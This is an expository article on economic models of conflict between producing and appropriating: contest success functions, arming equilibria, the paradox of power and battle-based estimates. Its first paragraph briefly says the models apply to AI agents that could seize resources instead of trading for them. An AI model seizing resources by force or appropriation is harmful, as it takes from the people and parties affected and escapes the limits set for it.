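# Appropriation versus production in economic models of conflict

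## The choice between producing and taking

Economic models of conflict describe actors who can use their resources to make goods, or to take goods from others and guard their own. The actors may be households, gangs, firms or states. The mathematics does not require them to be human, so the models are also relevant to AI agents that want resources and could either trade for them or seize them.

Two neighbours live on adjoining land, with no police or court within reach. Each has a year's labour to divide among ploughing, raiding and standing watch against raids. Ploughing adds to the harvest, while raiding and standing watch only affect who gets it. The best way for each neighbour to divide the year depends on how the other divides it.

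Standard models of markets and trade leave this problem out by assuming that ownership is enforced perfectly and at no cost, so that nobody can gain by raiding and nobody needs a watchman. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, call this the "Nirvana" assumption, a term borrowed from the economist Harold Demsetz, and complain that economists seldom state it openly. It also fits poorly with economists' usual premise of self-interest, since a thoroughly selfish person would use force whenever it was profitable.

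*Production* means using resources to make goods that someone can consume. *Appropriation* means using resources to take goods or resources from others, or to keep others from taking one's own. Guarding one's own field at night therefore counts as appropriation. *Arming*, written G, is the part of an actor's resources R that goes into appropriation.

Arming need not involve violence. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as any interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. This includes lobbying and lawsuits as well as war, so a legal budget counts as arming. They reserve the term "pure conflict" for cases in which outsiders get no benefit from the effort. A football match is not pure conflict, because the crowd enjoys it more when the teams try harder.

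*Anarchy* is a situation in which no higher authority enforces ownership or agreements. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, described it as "not chaos but rather a spontaneous order". *Secure property* is a state in which the holder of a good expects to keep all of it, whether by law, by deterrence or by convention. Anarchy is about who enforces a claim, while security is about how much of the good its holder will keep. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, treats perfectly secure property as the opposite extreme to anarchy, which is convenient but can obscure this difference and mislead. Grossman (2001), in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, argues that a state and a legal system are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to control what they hold. He suggests that even in a modern state, locking the door is probably the most important thing anyone does to secure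 property.

The models predict what the actors will choose by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor could do better by changing only their own choice. This outcome is not necessarily good for any of them.

### A contest over a fixed prize

The simplest model leaves the farming out. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, start from two identical rivals who contest a prize of fixed size 2R, which comes to R per head. Each chooses an amount of arming, taking the other's amount as given, and pays for it win or lose. In the plainest version they divide the prize in proportion to arming, so that rival 1 ends up with

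$$V_1 = \frac{G_1}{G_1 + G_2}\,2R - G_1$$

One can also read the fraction as rival 1's chance of winning the whole prize. The two readings are equivalent for actors who care only about their average winnings. The fraction is an example of a contest success function, the formula that turns arming into winnings. Its decisiveness m, which measures how strongly a lead in arming becomes a lead in winnings, is 1.

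Now hold G₂ fixed and look for rival 1's best reply. One more unit of arming costs 1 and brings in extra prize worth 2R·G₂/(G₁ + G₂)². Rival 1 should keep arming until that gain has fallen to 1, which happens when

$$G_1 = \sqrt{2R\,G_2} - G_2$$

Rival 2 faces the same calculation, so we can set G₁ = G₂ = G. Then 2G = √(2R·G), which gives G = R/2. Each rival spends R/2 and receives half the prize. That half is worth R, so each nets R/2.

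With R = 100, the prize is 200. Each side spends 50 on arms and receives 100, for a net gain of 50. Neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. Cutting it to 40 saves 10 but loses about 11 of the prize, and raising it to 60 uses 10 more but wins only about 9 more. If neither side had armed, each would have netted 100.

If neither rival arms, each expects to receive 100, which both prefer to the outcome they get. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because either rival could then bring a single unit of arming, take the entire 200 and net 199.

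The temptation to arm against an unarmed rival is partly due to the formula, which awards everything to the only armed side. Other formulas behave differently at zero. But the temptation remains when both sides keep a token force. If each holds 1 unit of arms, each nets 99. The best reply to a rival with 1 unit is about 13 units, which nets about 173. The best reply to 13 is about 38, the best reply to 38 is about 49, and the process settles at 50. It stops there because extra arms gain little against a rival who already has plenty. Against 100 units, the best reply is only about 41.

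If the rivals could credibly agree to share equally and stay unarmed, each would gain R/2, the amount each spends on arms. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that under anarchy, a contract is meaningful only if the parties can enforce it themselves. Their power to enforce it comes from the threat of force, so they would need arms to guarantee even an agreement to disarm.

### Prizes that the rivals produce

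Economists studied this kind of contest as *rent-seeking* before they applied it to war. Rent-seeking is the effort that firms, localities or interest groups put into winning something that already exists, such as a government budget or a promotion. The prize stays the same size whatever the contestants do. For the two neighbours, the size of the prize depends on their choices, because a raider can take only what somebody has grown, and time spent raiding reduces the harvest.

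*Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) systematically compares the two situations. They differ most clearly when more rivals arrive. A newcomer to the neighbours' valley brings labour that can be used to plough as well as fight, whereas joining a rent-seeking contest only adds another claimant to the same prize. The table below applies Hausken's payoff formulas to identical actors, again with a decisiveness of 1. The fixed prize is 200 in total. In the production case, each actor starts with resources of 100, and the actors compete for everything they produce.

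| Rivals | Fixed prize: arming each | Fixed prize: net gain each | Produced prize: arming each | Produced prize: consumption each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 44 | 22 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 18 | 2 | 90 | 10 |

With two rivals, the fixed-prize and production models happen to give the same numbers. As the number of rivals, n, rises above two, each rent-seeker arms less, because a small share of a fixed prize is not worth much effort. Each producer arms more, because there is more of other people's output to take and each keeps a smaller part of their own. Everyone's payoff falls in both models, but it falls faster with a fixed prize (as 1/n²) than with production (as 1/n).

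A newcomer in the production model adds resources, which Hausken describes as enlarging the pie. In this example, though, total consumption stays at 100 for any number of rivals, because each newcomer brings 100 units and causes 100 units of additional arming. With lower decisiveness, some of the newcomer's contribution would add to consumption.

The models also differ in how much can be wasted. Rent-seekers may together spend more than the rent is worth, a puzzle known in the rent-seeking literature as overdissipation. Neighbours who arm out of their own resources cannot spend more than they have, but every unit they spend on arms reduces the harvest, so as a group they would always do better without fighting. Which model suits a real dispute depends on where the prize comes from. Oil under a contested border looks much like a fixed prize, but the supply of grain can shrink because a farmer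 who expects to lose the crop may not sow.

### How the field developed

The idea is much older than the models. Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into war and contract in 1881. Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods others have produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya, who quote both, point out that war then dropped out of the theory Edgeworth helped to found.

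Trygve Haavelmo, far better known for his econometrics, wrote the first formal model of the choice between producing and taking in 1954. The model takes up eight pages of a book that, according to the University of Oslo's page on his *main research areas*, was about the causes of economic disparities between regions. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say this part of his work had no discernible impact, and Grossman adds that several later authors reinvented the model.

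In 1972, Winston Bush drew James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and other colleagues at the Center for Study of Public Choice into a weekly seminar on life without a state. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) surveys the resulting work. In Bush's model, which he extended with Lawrence Mayer in 1974, people can respect each other's property or prey on it, and they spend so much on predation that everyone ends up worse off. The seminar's members mostly pictured anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Several of them, including Buchanan and Tullock, concluded that people would do better with a state to enforce the rules. Grossman observes that the actors in Bush and Mayer's model put effort into seizing the claims of others but none expressly into defending their own.

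Jack Hirshleifer took up the trade-off between production and appropriation in 1988, and he and Grossman did most to bring it into mainstream economics. Their work and that of their followers made predictions about anarchy less uniformly bleak. Skaperdas showed in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (1992) that two actors need not fight even if they meet only once, though one may dominate the other when they cooperate. In *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995), Grossman and Kim separated offensive weapons from fortifications, which let them study an equilibrium in which nobody invests in attack and every claim is fully secure. Without an enforcer, the theory therefore allows anything from heavy arming to property that nobody tries to take, depending on conditions specified in the models, such as how well attack works against defence.

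### What conflict costs

How much economists lose by ignoring appropriation depends partly on how large the costs of conflict are. Skaperdas and Vaidya, whose survey was still under revision in April 2026, compare these costs with the deadweight cost of taxes and tariffs, a standard topic in economics courses. Deadweight cost is the value lost when taxes and tariffs discourage worthwhile work or trade. Estimates of it are small, ranging from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent of GDP for taxation and from 0.01 to 0.2 percent for trade restrictions.

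World military spending in 2023 was about 2.3 percent of world GDP, which matches the upper end of the tax estimates even without counting the damage from wars. Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the cost of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars to the United States alone at 4 to 6 trillion dollars, which Skaperdas and Vaidya convert into a perpetual annual cost of 1.25 to 2 percent of American GDP. Losses are much larger where the fighting takes place. One study of 115 conflicts found a cumulative loss of 13 percent of GDP over the ten years after a conflict began, and about 20 percent for civil wars. Organised crime can do similar damage without a war. After mafia activity intensified in Apulia and Basilicata, in southern Italy, output per head fell 16 percent below that of a comparison built from other regions.

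Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that conflict costs far exceed deadweight costs "by any measure". The evidence is strong for countries and regions with serious violence but weaker for a rich country at peace. Although later work on taxation favours lower figures, the highest estimate of its deadweight cost is 2.48 percent, which military spending of 2.3 percent does not exceed. Against that estimate, the conclusion depends on police, prisons, lawyers and locks, for which the survey gives examples but no total. The survey's figures cannot simply be added up, because some are budgets, others are estimates of lost output, and many come from places that researchers studied because the violence there was bad. Recovery is also possible. Twenty-five years after the American bombing of Vietnam, researchers found no lasting difference in poverty or infrastructure between heavily bombed regions and the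 rest.

Treating a military budget as waste can also mislead. In the fixed-prize contest, each rival spends R/2 that it would save if both disarmed. A rival that disarmed alone would save the same R/2 but lose a prize share worth R. The same holds for a state with a hostile neighbour, so the budget measures what insecurity costs both states together, not what either could save by disarming alone.

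The contest also uses up half of what is at stake, whereas no peaceful country spends close to half its output on guarding and taking. This is partly because a country's whole output is not at stake every year. But Grossman observes more broadly that most personal possessions and most international borders go unchallenged most of the time, some of them without the help of a law or a social norm.

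## How fighting effort determines who gets what

In the contest over a fixed prize, the rivals divided the prize in proportion to their arms. Other rules are possible, and the choice of rule affects how much the rivals arm and whether they could do without arms altogether. Under any such rule, called a contest success function, rival 1's probability of winning, p₁, rises with its own arming, G₁, and falls with its rival's, G₂. If there are no draws, the two probabilities add up to 1. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) compares a contest success function to a production function, which gives the output from a set of inputs. Unlike the inputs to production, the inputs to a contest work against each other.

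### Decisiveness

The economics of conflict mostly uses the *ratio form*:

$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}$$

Economists also call it the Tullock form, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking. Only the ratio of the two sides' arms matters, so 20 units against 10 give the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. The table shows the chance of winning for a side with slightly more arms than its rival and for a side with twice as many.

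| Decisiveness m | 10% more arms | Twice the arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |

At m = 0, arms make no difference and each side wins half the time. As m grows without limit, the contest turns into an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and the highest bidder is certain to win.

At m = 1, both sides win the same share of the prize per unit of arms. When m is above 1, the larger force wins more per unit. Suppose one side has 2 units and the other has 1. At m = 2, they win 80 and 20 percent of the prize on average, or 40 percent per unit for the stronger side and 20 percent for the weaker. At m = 0.5, the stronger side wins 29 percent per unit and the weaker wins 41 percent. De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, call contests with m below 1 "poor-rewarding"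 and the rest "rich-rewarding".

In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) argues that winning helps a side win again, so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness (m) is fairly low. Suppose two sides start with 60 and 40 percent of all arms, and each spends the same fraction of its winnings on arms for the next round. At m = 2, the stronger side's share of arms grows to 69 percent, then 84, then 96. At m = 1 it stays at 60, and at m = 0.5 it shrinks to 55 and then 53. Hirshleifer also applies this reasoning to strikes and lockouts, lawsuits, crime and political struggles over redistribution.

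### Whether the rivals can stay unarmed

The main alternative is the *logistic form*, which depends on the difference in arming:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(G_2 - G_1)}}$$

Here k measures how much each unit of difference counts. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares the two forms by imagining battles of 2 fighters against 1, 1,001 against 1,000, and 2,000 against 1,000. Suppose m = 1 and k is set so that both formulas give the larger side a 67 percent chance of winning at 2 against 1. At 1,001 against 1,000, the ratio form gives the larger side a 50 percent chance, while the logistic form still gives it 67 percent. At 2,000 against 1,000, the ratio form gives it 67 percent, while the logistic form makes its victory nearly certain. The ratio form is more believable for 1,001 against 1,000, since one extra fighter hardly matters among a thousand. It is less clear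 which form is better for 2,000 against 1,000, because a large force may gain more from outnumbering its opponent two to one than a pair of fighters would.

The formulas also give different results when one side is unarmed. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything to a rival with a single unit of arms. Under the logistic form, it still has some chance of winning, which is 27 percent when k = 0.02 and the rival has 50 units. Hirshleifer, whom Hwang quotes, thought the ratio form suited idealised conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He preferred a formula based on differences when the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, or the victor gets tired or distracted.

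In the earlier contest for a prize of 200, the ratio form ruled out peace without arms, but the logistic form allows it if k is low enough. When the two sides are equally armed, another unit of arms adds about 50k to a side's winnings, however many units they already have. If k is 0.01, the unit adds only 0.5, which is less than it costs, so neither side gains by starting to arm. If k is above 0.02, arming pays, but the rivals never settle on a level. Each tries to overtake the other until staying ahead would cost more than it could gain. One side then does better to disarm, and the race starts again. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say economists use the logistic form less because it often has no stable pair of choices.

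Giving an unarmed side some chance of winning is not enough to make peace stable, though, because stability also depends on how much a side gains from its first small amount of arms. Hwang's family of functions runs from the logistic form to the ratio form as a parameter ρ goes from 0 to 1. When ρ is between those values, an unarmed side can still win, but a small amount of arms raises its expected winnings by far more than the resources it uses. Both sides therefore arm a little. In the contest for 200, where R = 100, Hwang's solution for each side's arming is (kR/2)^(1/ρ). With k = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, each side holds 0.25 units of arms, whereas the logistic form with the same k allows complete disarmament.

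### Where the formulas come from

Skaperdas derived both forms in 1996 from a set of axioms, general requirements that a contest success function might reasonably meet. The chances must add up to 1, and more arms must improve a side's chances. Anonymity requires that only the amounts of arms matter, so that two sides that exchanged their arms would also exchange their chances. The remaining axioms concern contests with several rivals. If one of them drops out, the odds among the rest must stay in the same proportion, and must not depend on how many arms the absent rival has. Together, the axioms imply that

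$$p_i = \frac{f(G_i)}{f(G_1) + f(G_2) + \dots + f(G_n)}$$

for some increasing function f. If only the ratio of arms matters, f(G) must be G^m, which gives the ratio form. If only the difference matters, f(G) must be e^(kG), which gives the logistic form.

The axiom about absent rivals, known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is the most doubtful. If three rivals hold 50, 30 and 20 units and m = 1, the odds between the first two are 5 to 3 whether or not the third takes part. That is hard to believe if the third mostly attacks the first. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that many real contests violate the axiom.

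A different justification starts from luck on the battlefield. Suppose each side's performance equals its arms multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. Hirshleifer and John Riley set the basic result as an exercise in their 1992 textbook. If the random factors are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, each side's performance is also exponential, with a mean equal to its arms. When side 2's performance is x, side 1 beats it with probability e^(−x/G₁). Averaging over all possible values of x gives

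$$p_1 = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{G_2}\,e^{-x/G_2}\,e^{-x/G_1}\,dx = \frac{G_1}{G_1 + G_2}$$

which is the ratio form with m = 1. Hao Jia extended the result to any positive m and any number of rivals. The random factors then follow an inverse exponential distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than z is exp(−αz^(−m)), where α is a positive constant. With more than two rivals, no other distribution of independent random factors leads to the ratio form. A higher m means that luck plays a smaller part.

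The logistic form results if luck follows an extreme value distribution and is added to a side's arms rather than multiplied by them. The choice between the forms therefore depends partly on whether luck grows with the size of the forces. If it does, an advantage of 10 units matters less between large armies than between small ones, whereas it always counts the same if luck is the same size in every battle.

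Some contests lead to the ratio form without a special assumption about the distribution of luck. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run research trials, each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 20 of the 30 trials wins with probability 2/3. This is the ratio form with m = 1, although in the basic version the prize also grows with the total number of trials.

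### Built-in advantages and draws

Anonymity fails when one side has an advantage that does not come from its arms, such as high ground or a sympathetic judge. In 1998, Clark and Riis derived a version of the ratio form without that axiom. With two sides, one can write it as

$$p_1 = \frac{\varphi G_1^m}{\varphi G_1^m + (1-\varphi) G_2^m}$$

where φ is side 1's chance of winning when both sides have equal arms. If φ is 2/3 and m = 1, side 1 has an even chance with half its rival's arms. At m = 2, it needs 71 percent as many, so the same advantage makes up for a smaller shortage of arms when the contest is more decisive. Grossman and Kim used this form to separate attack from defence. In models of lawsuits, the advantage can belong to the side telling the truth, which gets more evidence for the same legal budget.

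To allow for draws, one can add a positive constant c to the bottom of the ratio form:

$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{c + G_1^m + G_2^m}$$

The probability of a draw is c divided by the same denominator. With m = 1 and c = 20, half of all fights end in a draw when each side has 10 units, but only 9 percent do when each has 100. Jia derived a function of this kind by assuming that neither side wins unless it outperforms the other by some minimum margin.

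Peace without arms can be stable if the contest can end in a draw. Suppose a draw in the contest for 200 leaves each side with its original half. The first unit of arms against an unarmed rival is then worth about 100/c, so neither side gains by arming if c is at least 100. The basic ratio form rules out such a peace because even slight arming against an unarmed rival raises a side's share from half the prize to all of it. That jump depends on the assumption that one side always wins.

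### Chances and shares

*Risk-neutral* actors care only about average winnings, so a given chance of winning the whole prize is worth the same to them as that share of it. Taylor (2024) explicitly assumes risk neutrality in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, which models a government that offers resources to rebels whose strength is uncertain.

The equivalence does not hold for actors who dislike risk. Suppose the satisfaction an actor gets from an amount of goods is its square root. A guaranteed 100 then gives a satisfaction of 10, while an even chance of 200 or nothing gives about 7.1 on average. This actor would accept a guaranteed share of 50 instead of fighting for all 200. Someone who needs 150 to survive would rather gamble on the whole 200, since a share of 100 is not enough.

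A chance of winning the whole prize also differs from a proportional share of it when fighting destroys part of the prize, because dividing it peacefully avoids the loss. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide.

### Estimates from battles

In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Three years later, Hwang produced some. One data set covers 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and records who won and how many troops each side had. Hwang randomly chose whether to enter each battle from the winner's or the loser's side, then estimated how the chance of winning depended on troop numbers, allowing for differences between armies and between wars. The estimate of m in the ratio form was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12. For 188 observations from the Second World War, it was 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68.

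At those values, a side with twice its rival's strength would win 62 percent of the time in the seventeenth century and 91 percent in the Second World War. The estimates lie on opposite sides of m = 1, above which the stronger side gets more per unit of arms. But they do not show that war became that much more decisive, because the seventeenth-century estimate is based on numbers of soldiers and the Second World War estimate on ratios of combat power. Headcounts leave out weapons and training, and a poor measure of strength makes strength seem to matter less than it does.

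The seventeenth-century data favour the ratio form over the logistic form. The ratio form correctly predicted 68 percent of outcomes, compared with 65 percent for the logistic form, and it fitted the data considerably better as measured by likelihood, the standard statistical measure. Hwang also used the data to estimate ρ, which equals 1 for the ratio form and 0 for the logistic form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. The Second World War data cannot distinguish between the two forms because they contain only ratios.

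Recorded troop numbers let researchers compare the ratio and logistic forms. The ratio form is the logistic form applied to the logarithm of arms, so the two fit equally well if researchers have to infer each side's strength from the results alone. Jia and colleagues report similar trouble telling the logistic form from the *probit* form, which assumes that luck follows a normal distribution. One study found the probit form clearly better on three data sets, another found the logistic form better on six, and a survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data.

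Effort is also hard to measure, since morale, intelligence and logistics affect a battle but are hard to quantify. And the course of a contest can change how hard the sides try. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. He also excluded games after 31 March, when some teams had little left to play for. Armies may likewise send reserves to a battle that is going badly, which makes it hard to tell whether effort affected the result or the reverse.

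The choice of form matters because some theoretical results hold for only one form. Sun, Xu and Zhou (2023), in *Effort Discrimination and Curvature of Contest Technology in Conflict Networks*, compare two versions of a model in which rivals fight several battles at once. Each rival must put the same effort into every battle in the first version, but can choose the effort for each battle separately in the second. Under the ratio form, total effort and payoffs are the same in both versions for a broad class of symmetric networks. In an example with three rivals and four battles, each rival's total effort is 3.04 in both versions under the ratio form. Under a different form, it falls from 3.03 to 2.68 when rivals can choose separately.

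More recent work fits whole models of conflict to data. Sun and colleagues note that in 2017 König and others estimated a model based on the ratio form for the Great War of Africa. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015) estimates how much states gain by moving first, and finds little advantage in interstate wars but a substantial one in lesser disputes. In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), Kenkel and Ramsay estimate the strength of coalitions while allowing for allies who leave the fighting to others. According to a summary on the political science site Poliscidata, Kenkel and Ramsay use the escalation and outcomes of international disputes to infer how effectively each country turns material resources into military power.

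## How much goes into arming, and who gains from it

How much the rivals arm depends on the cost of arms and the contest success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out the standard model for rivals who fight over what they produce.

Side 1 starts with resources R₁, a mixture of land and labour that its rival cannot seize. It turns part of them, G₁, into arms, one for one, and makes goods from the rest at a rate of β₁ goods per unit. Side 2 does the same with R₂, G₂ and β₂. The goods of both sides form a single pot:

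$$Y = \beta_1(R_1 - G_1) + \beta_2(R_2 - G_2)$$

Side 1 receives p₁Y and side 2 receives p₂Y, where p₁ and p₂ follow the ratio form with decisiveness m. The pot Y is an accounting device, since a side that gets 60 percent of it could equally be keeping 60 percent of its own harvest and taking 60 percent of its neighbour's. The model does not separate attack from defence, because each side uses the same arms for both.

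### Two equal sides

Suppose each side has resources R and makes one good per unit. Side 1 takes G₂ as given and considers one more unit of arms. The unit raises its share of the pot by m·p₁p₂/G₁, which is the slope of the ratio form. It also takes one good out of the pot, but side 1 would have received only the fraction p₁ of that good, so that fraction is all it loses. Side 1 should keep arming until the gain equals the loss:

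$$\frac{m\,p_1 p_2}{G_1}\,Y = p_1 \quad\text{or}\quad G_1 = m\,p_2\,Y$$

The same reasoning for side 2 gives G₂ = m·p₁Y. Equal sides each get half the pot, and the pot is 2(R − G), so G = m(R − G). Solving for G gives

$$G = \frac{m}{m+1}R \quad\text{and consumption of}\quad \frac{R}{m+1}\ \text{each}$$

With R = 100, each side consumes 67 at m = 0.5, 50 at m = 1 and 33 at m = 2. If property were secure, neither side would arm and each would consume 100.

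At m = 1, each side holds 50 units of arms and gets half of a pot of 100. If one side raised its arms to 60, it would get 55 percent of a pot of 90, and if it cut them to 40, it would get 44 percent of a pot of 110. Either way it would end up with about 49. The rivals arm this heavily partly because a side that makes arms instead of goods loses only half of those goods, while its opponent loses the other half.

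At m = 1, the contest over a fixed prize of 2R gave the same numbers, and the algebra shows why. Side 1's share of the pot is G₁/(G₁ + G₂), and the two sides' arms reduce the pot by G₁ + G₂. Side 1 therefore loses exactly G₁, just as if it had paid for its arms out of its own pocket:

$$\frac{G_1}{G_1+G_2}\,(2R - G_1 - G_2) = \frac{G_1}{G_1+G_2}\,2R - G_1$$

The two models differ at other values of m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that with a fixed prize, each rival puts mR/2 into arms, which is 25 at m = 0.5 and 100 at m = 2. With production, each puts in 33 and 67. In the fixed-prize contest at m = 2, arms use up everything the rivals win. Above that, the formula gives a level of arming greater than a rival's expected winnings, so a rational contestant would rather stay out. Producers never reach this point because the pot shrinks as they arm, which makes further arming less attractive.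 Even at m = 4, each producer consumes 20.

### More than two rivals

With n rivals, the slope of the ratio form is m·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/Gᵢ, and the condition for the best level of arms becomes

$$G_i = m\,(1-p_i)\,Y$$

When all the rivals are equal, pᵢ is 1/n and the pot is n(R − G). Substituting gives G = m(n − 1)(R − G), so

$$G = \frac{m(n-1)}{1+m(n-1)}R \quad\text{and consumption of}\quad \frac{R}{1+m(n-1)}\ \text{each}$$

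Decisiveness and the number of opponents enter the formula only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. Three rivals at m = 1 consume 33 each, as do two rivals at m = 2.

| Rivals | m = 0.5: consumption each | m = 0.5: total | m = 2: consumption each | m = 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 133 | 33 | 67 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 33 | 167 | 11 | 56 |
| 10 | 18 | 182 | 5 | 53 |

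Total consumption stays at 100 as n grows only when m = 1. At lower m, each newcomer raises the total, although everyone already there ends up with less. At higher m, each newcomer brings 100 units but increases total arming by more than that, so the total falls. As n grows, total consumption approaches R/m, which is 200 at m = 0.5 and 50 at m = 2.

The formula assumes that every rival can reach every other rival's output equally easily. Villages along a valley could raid only their neighbours, so in their case n should be the number of rivals within reach.

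### Rich and poor

If the sides differ in wealth but not in productivity, the richer side does not arm more or win more of the pot. Side 1's wealth, R₁, enters its condition, G₁ = m·p₂Y, only as part of the total. Each side gives up one good for each unit of arms, and both are fighting over the same pot.

The two sides must arm equally. If side 1 had more arms, it would also have the larger share, so p₂ would be less than p₁. But side 1's arming is m·p₂Y and side 2's is m·p₁Y, so side 1 would then have fewer arms, which is a contradiction. Each side therefore devotes m/(m + 1) times the average of R₁ and R₂ to arms and consumes 1/(m + 1) times that average.

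Suppose the two sides have resources of 120 and 80, and m = 1. Each spends 50 on arms, which is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. The richer side produces 70 goods and the poorer side 30, and each consumes 50. Under secure property they would have consumed 120 and 80. Hirshleifer called the poorer side's relative gain the *paradox of power*. In the strong form, as here, the two sides end up equal. In the weak form, the richer side stays ahead, but by a smaller proportion than it started with.

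The paradox is about relative positions, and the poorer side in this example still loses 30 compared with secure property. When decisiveness is low, the poorer side can gain outright. If m = 0.5 and the sides have 150 and 50, each spends 33 on arms and consumes 67, so the poorer side ends up 17 better off than under secure property. It would therefore have no reason to welcome an authority that enforced existing holdings, even though fighting wastes a third of what the two sides could produce.

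The strong form requires the poorer side to have enough resources to match its rival's arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the exact condition: R₂ must be more than m/(m + 2) times R₁. The poorer side needs more than a fifth of the richer side's resources at m = 0.5, a third at m = 1 and two thirds at m = 4. Hwang's estimates of m from battles, which may be unreliable, would put the threshold at 26 percent in the seventeenth century and 63 percent in the Second World War.

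Below the threshold, the poorer side puts all its resources into arms and still has fewer arms than its rival. The next table shows the solutions for total resources of 200 units.

| Resources (rich, poor) | m = 1: arming | m = 1: consumption | m = 4: arming | m = 4: consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 |
| 120, 80 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 |
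| 160, 40 | 49, 40 | 61, 49 | 61, 40 | 84, 15 |

In the last row, the richer side starts with four times as much as the poorer. At m = 1 it ends with only 1.2 times as much, which is the weak form. The poorer side makes nothing but consumes 49, more than the 40 it could have made in peace. At m = 4 the richer side ends with 5.5 times as much. The poorer side has about two thirds of its rival's arms but gets only 15 percent of the pot, because the contest is so decisive. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, likewise conclude that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when decisiveness is high enough.

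Attitudes to risk can also upset the equality if the winner takes the whole pot. Suppose one side is risk-averse, so that its satisfaction is the square root of what it consumes. For a given pot and given chances of winning, its best level of arms is then twice that of a risk-neutral side. The goods it gives up to arm are ones it would enjoy only after winning, when it already has plenty, and the arms make it less likely to end up with nothing. If both sides are risk-averse in this way, they still have equal chances, but at m = 1 they spend 67 percent of their combined resources on arms instead of 50 percent. If only one side is, its chance of winning rises to 59 percent, whether it is the richer or the poorer. The strong form therefore fails here because of risk aversion only when the sides differ in how much they dislike risk.

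The same argument for equal arming works with any number of rivals, provided none runs out of resources. In *Two-aggregate games*, Cornes, Hartley and Tamura (2019) study the general problem of many rivals who differ from one another.

Economists have used the paradox to explain why political systems often redistribute income from rich to poor, and why small nations sometimes defeat large ones, as in Vietnam. Neither case fits the model closely. In the model, the poorer side arms heavily because all of its rival's output is at stake, but American output was never at stake in Vietnam. A model in which the two sides value the prize differently might suit that war better. Redistribution is closer to the model because taxes apply to what the rich produce, but voting gives the poor political influence without their having to spend resources on it.

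### When one side is more productive

When the sides differ in productivity, arms no longer cost them the same. A unit of arms costs side 1 β₁ goods and side 2 β₂ goods, so the conditions become

$$\beta_1 G_1 = m\,p_2\,Y \quad\text{and}\quad \beta_2 G_2 = m\,p_1\,Y$$

Adding the two gives the total output lost to arming, which is mY because the shares add up to 1. Output is therefore

$$Y = \frac{\beta_1 R_1 + \beta_2 R_2}{m+1}$$

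The top of this fraction is potential output, meaning what the two sides would make if neither armed. They waste the fraction m/(m + 1) of it no matter how wealth and productivity are distributed between them, as long as both still produce something. Dividing one condition by the other, and using the ratio form for the shares, gives

$$\frac{G_2}{G_1} = \left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right)^{\frac{1}{m+1}}$$

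so the less productive side arms more.

Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, m = 1, and productivity is 2 for side 1 and 1 for side 2. Potential output is 300, so the pot is 150 and arming uses up the other 150. Side 2 has √2 times as many arms as side 1, so 2G₁ + 1.41G₁ = 150. Side 1 therefore puts 43.9 units of resources into arms, and side 2 puts in 62.1.

| | Side 1 (productivity 2) | Side 2 (productivity 1) |
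|---|---|---|
| Arming | 43.9 | 62.1 |
| Goods produced | 112.1 | 37.9 |
| Share of the pot | 41% | 59% |
| Consumption | 62.1 | 87.9 |
| Consumption under secure property | 200 | 100 |

Side 1 makes three quarters of the goods but consumes less than half of them. In a competitive market, it would earn twice as much as side 2 because its resources are twice as productive. Without enforcement, that higher productivity means side 1 gives up two goods for each unit of arms, while side 2 gives up only one and has as much to win.

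In the original 1992 paper, which also allows for peace without arms, Skaperdas uses "power" to mean a side's share of the pot. Other things being equal, an actor has less power the more valuable its resources are, when they are valued by their marginal productivity, the extra output from one more unit. This goes against the common assumption that productive actors are powerful.

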